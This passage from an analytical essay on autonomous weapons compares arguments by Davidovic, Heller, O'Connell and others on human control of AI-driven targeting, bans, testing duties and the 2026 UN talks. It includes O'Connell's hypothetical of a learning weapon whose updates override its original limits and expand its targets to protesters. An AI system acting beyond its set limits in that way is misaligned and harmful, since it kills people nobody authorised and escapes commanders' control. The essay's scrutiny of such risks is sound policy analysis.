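The agent's features reinforce each other. Developers can write a rule for when the agent must consult a person, but the language model interprets the rule, and its stored memory can change the interpretation. The agent may also treat two situations differently when they look identical to an observer, which makes it hard to tell whether it made a mistake or acted on information the observer didn't have. Davidovic concludes that this makes it much harder, and perhaps impossible, to say who is responsible for a bad outcome.

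Davidovic proposes a minimum standard that people with different ideas of control could accept: human judgment must be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. Davidovic uses "explains" in the everyday sense, to mean the factors people would mention first if asked why something happened. Data fusion often explains why a military struck one target and not another. If a software agent does the fusion, Davidovic argues, the human role no longer meets even this minimum.

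### Three objections

One objection is that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, but replies that at some point they are too far from the outcome. She argues that the agent reworks its orders and revises its plans so much that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain what happens. This is overstated, because the commander's order explains why the agent was looking at trucks. But it doesn't explain why the agent selected one truck rather than another, which is what an investigator would want to know.

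The reply is consistent with Davidovic's earlier defence of the officer who programs an automatic base defence. That officer chose the conditions for an attack, but nobody chose the agent's reasons for trusting one camera over another. Nobody chooses exactly which features an ordinary neural network uses to recognise a tank either, and Davidovic agrees that older systems are opaque too, but argues that agents make the problem worse. The difference is therefore one of degree, and Davidovic acknowledges that how much is too much remains one of the most important questions in the debate.

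Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who want human judgment. But the agent handles so much data that nobody could follow it in real time, so another AI system would have to check its work. The human would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether there was a hostage on the truck. Davidovic leaves open whether that would be enough.

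This is convincing for live supervision but less so for reviews after a strike, which Davidovic also thinks would need an agent. If the system keeps good records, a person could take a single strike and look through the reports the agent discarded. The records might not show why it discarded them, and the review would come too late for the victims. But the review could still show who had known about the weakness, which is the kind of evidence Heller's programmer case depends on.

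An officer who makes the final decision, and reasons well about the evidence an agent has selected, may still have little influence on who dies. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who relies on the police. The police tell the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun the killer used, but they leave out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person, and the main explanation is the missing video rather than the prosecutor's signature on the papers.

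The comparison shows that a careful decision can mean little if someone else has filtered the evidence. It also illustrates the responsibility problem, because no one can blame an agent for leaving out a report in the way they can blame the police officer who hid the alibi. But Davidovic has chosen a case in which the missing evidence would have settled the matter. If the agent passes on everything important, the military officer's judgment may matter a great deal, for instance in deciding whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive. A prosecutor who knows that the police filter their evidence can also ask whether there is an alibi, and a military officer with enough time can ask for the original footage.

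Davidovic first requires human judgment to be a "key part" of the explanation, but in answering this objection asks only that it be at least a part. An officer who weighs civilian deaths and sometimes refuses a strike would probably meet the weaker requirement. The argument depends on the stronger one, which people who want human control for different reasons may not all accept.

### A conditional conclusion

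Davidovic concludes in the abstract that militaries cannot justifiably use some of these agents under current and foreseeable conditions. The introduction makes this conclusion conditional on ethical use requiring context-appropriate human judgment and control. Davidovic has questioned the value of that requirement since the 2022 essay. Even the 2026 paper calls a final human sign-off "window-dressing" when an agent has done the real work, and argues that governments should rely less on it. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and decide to drop the requirement rather than the agents.

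Which of these follows depends on the purpose of the human judgment. Davidovic writes that people in this part of the kill chain become ineffectual for "almost any purpose", but safety may be an exception. An officer who spots a school bus and refuses the strike has saved lives, even if the agent's selection of evidence explains all the strikes that go ahead. Tests could show whether such refusals outweigh the delays and mistakes that approval adds. The standard suits responsibility better than safety, since it is hard to blame an officer for a death best explained by a report they never saw.

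## Proposed bans and Davidovic's alternatives

By the middle of a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Such rules could ban every weapon that picks its own targets, ban only those that attack people, or restrict how militaries use these weapons without banning any. Supporters of a ban disagree about what it should cover.

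### What supporters would ban

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that campaigns for new international law to keep human control over force. The coalition and Human Rights Watch, which helped to found it, want a treaty that would prohibit states from using weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, or autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules that keep people in control. HARPY might therefore remain legal, since it attacks radars. The automatic base defence that Davidovic imagines would be illegal however accurate it was, because it attacks soldiers.

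Besides the dignity objection, Stop Killer Robots warns that such weapons could reinforce racial bias. Human Rights Watch adds that machines would struggle to tell civilians from fighters and that nobody would be held responsible for the deaths. Better data might reduce bias and recognition errors, so these problems alone would justify a ban only until engineers fixed them. The case for permanently banning weapons that target people depends much more on dignity.

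Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at Notre Dame, makes a more sweeping case in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*. She has in mind weapons that choose targets nobody knew about at launch and keep learning, so that what they learn can override their original limits. A programmer might name members of ISIS as the targets, and the system might then "learn" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran. The Iranian government calls the protesters terrorists and puts them under surveillance, so much of the data that identifies ISIS members would fit the protesters too. O'Connell argues that a weapon this unpredictable could kill indiscriminately, which is a recognised ground for banning it.

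She also worries that such a weapon could start a war. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. If a weapon misread a border incident and opened fire, the attack would break that rule even if it hit only soldiers. The Geneva talks don't cover this danger, because they deal with how weapons behave once a war has begun.

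Both arguments are weaker against a weapon whose software stays fixed after testing. O'Connell has another that doesn't depend on unpredictability. The law expects commanders to oversee operations, and she thinks respect for human dignity requires a person to be present when someone decides to kill. She endorses four conditions proposed by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

- a person fully understands the situation in which the specific attack takes place;
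- they can notice unexpected changes;
- they have time to think about the significance of the attack;
- they can suspend or abort it.

O'Connell accepts that these conditions amount to a ban on autonomous systems. Read strictly, they would rule out HARPY and also a ship's automatic defences, since nobody has time to deliberate about an incoming missile. She doesn't discuss an exception for such defences, though an argument about conscience in killing gives little reason to refuse one.

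O'Connell argues that existing law prohibits these weapons because it rests on moral principles that states cannot reinterpret or repeal. She thinks a treaty would mainly teach engineers and officials what the law requires. Governments that believe law comes only from what states agree to will not accept this view, and a treaty would need some of them to agree.

### Why opponents reject a general ban

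Heller thinks it is wrong to reject autonomous weapons if they would kill fewer civilians, and cause less needless suffering among combatants, than human soldiers would. But he would still prohibit many uses of them. He would let a military use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers could, and the state that wants to use it must show this. He expects some weapons to pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks they may not pass for decades, or ever, in close fighting in a crowded city. If they never pass anywhere, he promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

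Critics object that complying with the law takes human judgment. Heller replies that most of the law's rules depend on what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whether or not they want to fight, and one who wants to give up has not surrendered until they raise their hands or wave a white flag. A machine could learn to recognise such signs, and people often misread them. Heller concedes that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. His examples are mostly about telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. They help less with the rule on excessive civilian harm, because an attacker cannot see how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

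He also thinks militaries can train machines more thoroughly than soldiers. A machine can go through far more practice situations because it doesn't eat or sleep. Fear of death is one of the main causes of bad decisions in combat, and no exercise can realistically recreate it for soldiers. Machines don't need training to cope with it.

The U.S. government made a related argument in Geneva, in a statement that O'Connell quotes. It told other states that new technology could reduce the risk to civilians and that they should encourage it rather than "stigmatize or ban" it. The only limits would then be those in existing law, such as the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. O'Connell replies that the argument covers conduct on the battlefield but not whether the state had a right to use force at all.

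Her reply points to a gap in Heller's test, which compares weapons and soldiers within a given combat situation. Suppose soldiers carry out 20 wrongful strikes in 1,000 attacks and an autonomous weapon carries out only 12. If the weapon is so cheap and safe for its owner that the military attacks 2,000 times instead, it will carry out 24 wrongful strikes. The weapon passes the test, but more people die wrongly. Heller could count the extra attacks against the weapon, since he judges weapons by their consequences, but he would need evidence about how it changes a government's willingness to attack, which no trial of the weapon itself can provide.

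### The UN talks at the end of 2026

On 6 November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the third year running, with 156 states in support (de Silva de Alwis, 2026, *Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches*). Talks on the rules themselves take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. These countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

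The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who writes for a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, reports that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Løvold's account, the protocol had become a "framework protocol" by Friday afternoon, a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still called on states to "negotiate" it and to include "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three both phrases were gone because Russia had objected.

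States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

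Løvold supports a treaty and is partly describing a closed meeting, but the news reports match his account of the outcome and of Russian and US opposition. He concludes that states wanting binding rules must now seek them outside the convention. There they could write a stronger text that Russia and the United States couldn't veto, but neither country would have to join.

### Just preparation for war

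Davidovic's work with Mitt Regan of Georgetown University starts from what a state owes others when it develops a weapon. Philosophers have long asked when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A newer part of just war theory, *jus ante bellum*, covers how it may prepare. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic accept that a state may maintain an army and invest in AI-enabled weapons to protect people's basic rights. In return, they argue, the state must test the weapons rigorously before deploying them and develop them in ways that don't frighten other states into deploying untested ones.

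The duty to test applies to all AI-enabled weapons, including software like Lavender that only recommends targets. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could exclude such software.

Regan and Davidovic call the testing process TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that the weapon meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the user's goals. A weapon could pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it recognised armed people as accurately as its buyers asked but was used in a region where many civilians carry guns.

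Such testing is unusually hard. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan point out that the same object-recognition algorithm might help a tank navigate and help another system choose targets. It might then pass its output to a second algorithm that recommends actions to a commander. Testing the algorithm alone would miss errors in how the parts work together, and operators with different training might respond differently to the same display. They therefore want testers to examine the algorithm, the people using it, the connected systems and realistic operations.

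Regan and Davidovic also ask for the following:

- **Testing throughout the weapon's life.** Testers must define the conditions in which the weapon works and test again when those conditions change. If the weapon's own parameters change enough, they should treat it as a new weapon.
- **Gradual fielding.** A military should first allow only some functions, or only low-risk unsupervised tasks, and permit more as evidence builds up. A hospital gives a trainee doctor more freedom in the same way.
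- **Comparison with alternatives.** Testers should ask whether a person or a simpler machine would do the job better. A weapon can be accurate and still be worse than what the military already has.

This approach addresses the problem that averages can hide rare but dangerous failures. A weapon tested on desert roads would have to pass new tests before a commander used it in a town. During a limited first deployment, people could watch for vehicles the tests had left out. But commanders at war have strong reasons to use weapons outside the approved conditions. Regan and Davidovic also admit that testers cannot cover every situation, so militaries may have to accept some risk of failure and design weapons to fail without causing harm.

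### How fear spreads untested weapons

A state that tests its weapons carefully can still make the world more dangerous if those weapons frighten a rival. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state arms itself, perhaps only for defence, and its rival feels less safe and arms too. The first state then takes the rival's response as proof of a threat. The pressure to arm is worst when attacking seems easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

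AI can make both conditions worse. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but not the software that selects a drone's targets. Even a correct estimate of a rival's software may be out of date within months. If a government believes that a machine-speed attack would leave it no time to respond, striking first becomes more attractive, and its generals may decide they don't have time for a year of testing.

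To slow this down, Regan and Davidovic want governments to stop announcing an "AI arms race" or promising overwhelming superiority. They also propose confidence-building measures, which states used during the Cold War to reduce the risk that a misunderstanding would lead to nuclear war. A state could publicly commit to legal review and testing, then agree on common definitions with its rivals. It could publish how it tests weapons without revealing their technical details, and share methods for shutting down a system that leaves its permitted area. Later, states could agree on codes of conduct and allow some inspection, perhaps by letting outsiders watch a weapon operate.

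Whether rivals would comply depends on what each gains by rushing. In the invented scores below, each state chooses between full testing and hasty deployment, and a higher score means a better outcome for that state.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | 4 | 1 |
| State rushes | 3 | 2 |

With these scores, the state prefers to test if its rival tests, because rushing would only leave it with an unreliable weapon. If it thinks its rival will test with probability *p*, testing scores 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and rushing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Testing is better when *p* is above one half, so a measure that raises *p* from 40 to 60 per cent would change the state's decision from rushing to testing.

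If a head start over a careful rival is worth more than shared caution, the 4 and the 3 trade places. Rushing then scores one point more whatever the rival does, so reassurance alone can't change the decision. States would need a penalty for rushing, or a good chance of catching anyone who did.

The first set of scores has some merit, since a weapon that fails outside familiar conditions may kill its owner's troops. But governments often talk as if the second set were correct. The full title of the US military's January 2026 AI strategy, as Davidovic cites it, includes the words "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", which is the kind of language Regan and Davidovic warn against.

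Checking compliance would also be difficult. Regan and Davidovic describe a public commitment to testing as a "costly signal", but a state gives up little by making one if nobody can tell when the state breaks it. An inspection doesn't cover updates that engineers install afterward. Sharing methods for shutting down runaway systems is easier, because a state may benefit when its rival's weapons are safer. Sharing them might also make those weapons more effective, and Regan and Davidovic accept that states would have to weigh this risk.

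### What Davidovic would exclude

In the 2022 essay, Davidovic says in brackets that militaries should not use AI in some cases, and gives "killer robots using facial recognition" as an example, but offers no argument. The remark is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that the moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets depends on what works better. By that standard, a facial-recognition weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier would seem acceptable. Davidovic may doubt that such a weapon is possible, or may think targeting people by their faces is wrong for a separate reason, but doesn't say which.

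The 2026 paper considers a ban on language-model agents that do data fusion and intelligence analysis. Davidovic rejects it as unrealistic because militaries and industry already use such agents for these and similar purposes. Davidovic leaves open whether states ought to ban the agents in an ideal world, but thinks the answer could affect how states regulate them in this one. Neither the 2022 essay nor the 2026 paper takes a position on banning autonomous weapons in general.

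The widespread use of agents is a weak reason to call this ban unrealistic, since a bank can go on using them to detect fraud while a treaty keeps them out of targeting. O'Connell's answer to claims of inevitability also applies, since a state that broke the ban would be a lawbreaker however common the technology was. But her answer doesn't help detect violations, which would be hard because an agent that tracks supply trucks for a logistics officer could track enemy trucks for a targeting officer with much the same software.

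In place of a ban, Davidovic offers four recommendations:

1. Stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard in parts of the kill chain where it has no real effect, because it distracts from measures that might work.
2. Develop new ways to test agents, including deliberate attempts to make them fail, trials in real conditions and tests of agents together with their human operators.
3. Require stronger oversight of agents, including rules that the language model does not itself interpret.
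4. Where people still exercise judgment, limit how far removed it can be from the outcome. The limit should depend on why people want human judgment and on how law and ordinary language explain outcomes.

The third recommendation would change how the agent searches for the hostage. Engineers could write ordinary code that blocks any report on a truck until two separate sensors agree, instead of leaving the language model to interpret a rule about when to consult a person. Davidovic also suggests "counterfactual real-time processing", which presumably means rerunning the analysis with something changed, for instance to see whether the agent still picks the same truck without the patch of blue. Such checks might show that a conclusion is fragile, but they would not show that it is correct.

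The fourth recommendation would also affect people who supervise one agent through another. Davidovic thinks they would need different training and the military would need a different way to assign responsibility. Davidovic doesn't propose a specific limit on distance, which leaves the hardest part of the recommendation to whoever writes the policy. Davidovic's 2026 article in a University of Iowa law journal, *Without a Human-in-the-Loop*, is also about ways to reduce the ethical risks of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

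M. L. Cummings, whom the 2026 paper cites, goes further in restricting the technology. The title of Cummings's 2025 conference paper calls for *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*. Such a rule would stop Davidovic's agents from firing weapons, because they contain language models, which are a form of generative AI. Whether it would also stop them from preparing the evidence depends on whether data fusion counts as "weapon control". The rule would not affect HARPY, which finds radars without generative AI. By contrast, a ban on autonomous weapons would cover some old machines but not a language model that advises an officer.

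### Where the positions divide

| | Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and O'Connell | Heller | Davidovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated killing | Wrong even if the machine is accurate | Acceptable if it reduces suffering | Unpersuaded in 2022 that it is wrong in itself |
| Civilian harm | Machines are too unreliable or unpredictable | Compare them with soldiers in each situation | Test them throughout their life and compare alternatives |
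| Accountability | People must control the use of force | A gap matters only if soldiers leave a smaller one | Assign responsibility in advance, though agents may defeat this |
| Feasibility | Worth pursuing despite opposition from major powers | The state must prove its weapon is good enough | A ban on agents for data fusion is unrealistic |

Better evidence could lead the two sides to agree about civilian harm, but it would not settle the moral objection, which doesn't depend on accuracy. In practice, they therefore disagree most about accurate weapons that attack people. Heller would allow these weapons if they passed his test, while the campaigners would not allow them even then.

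The testing that Regan and Davidovic demand could help with accountability whether or not a ban is justified, because test records show who knew about a weapon's weaknesses. The records help less when a state keeps them secret, and states usually have military reasons to do so.

A state can also start testing its own weapons without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree to a treaty. It can combine testing with a ban, for example by refusing to build autonomous weapons that target people while requiring lifelong testing of its ship defences, its radar-hunting drones and the software that recommends targets to its officers.
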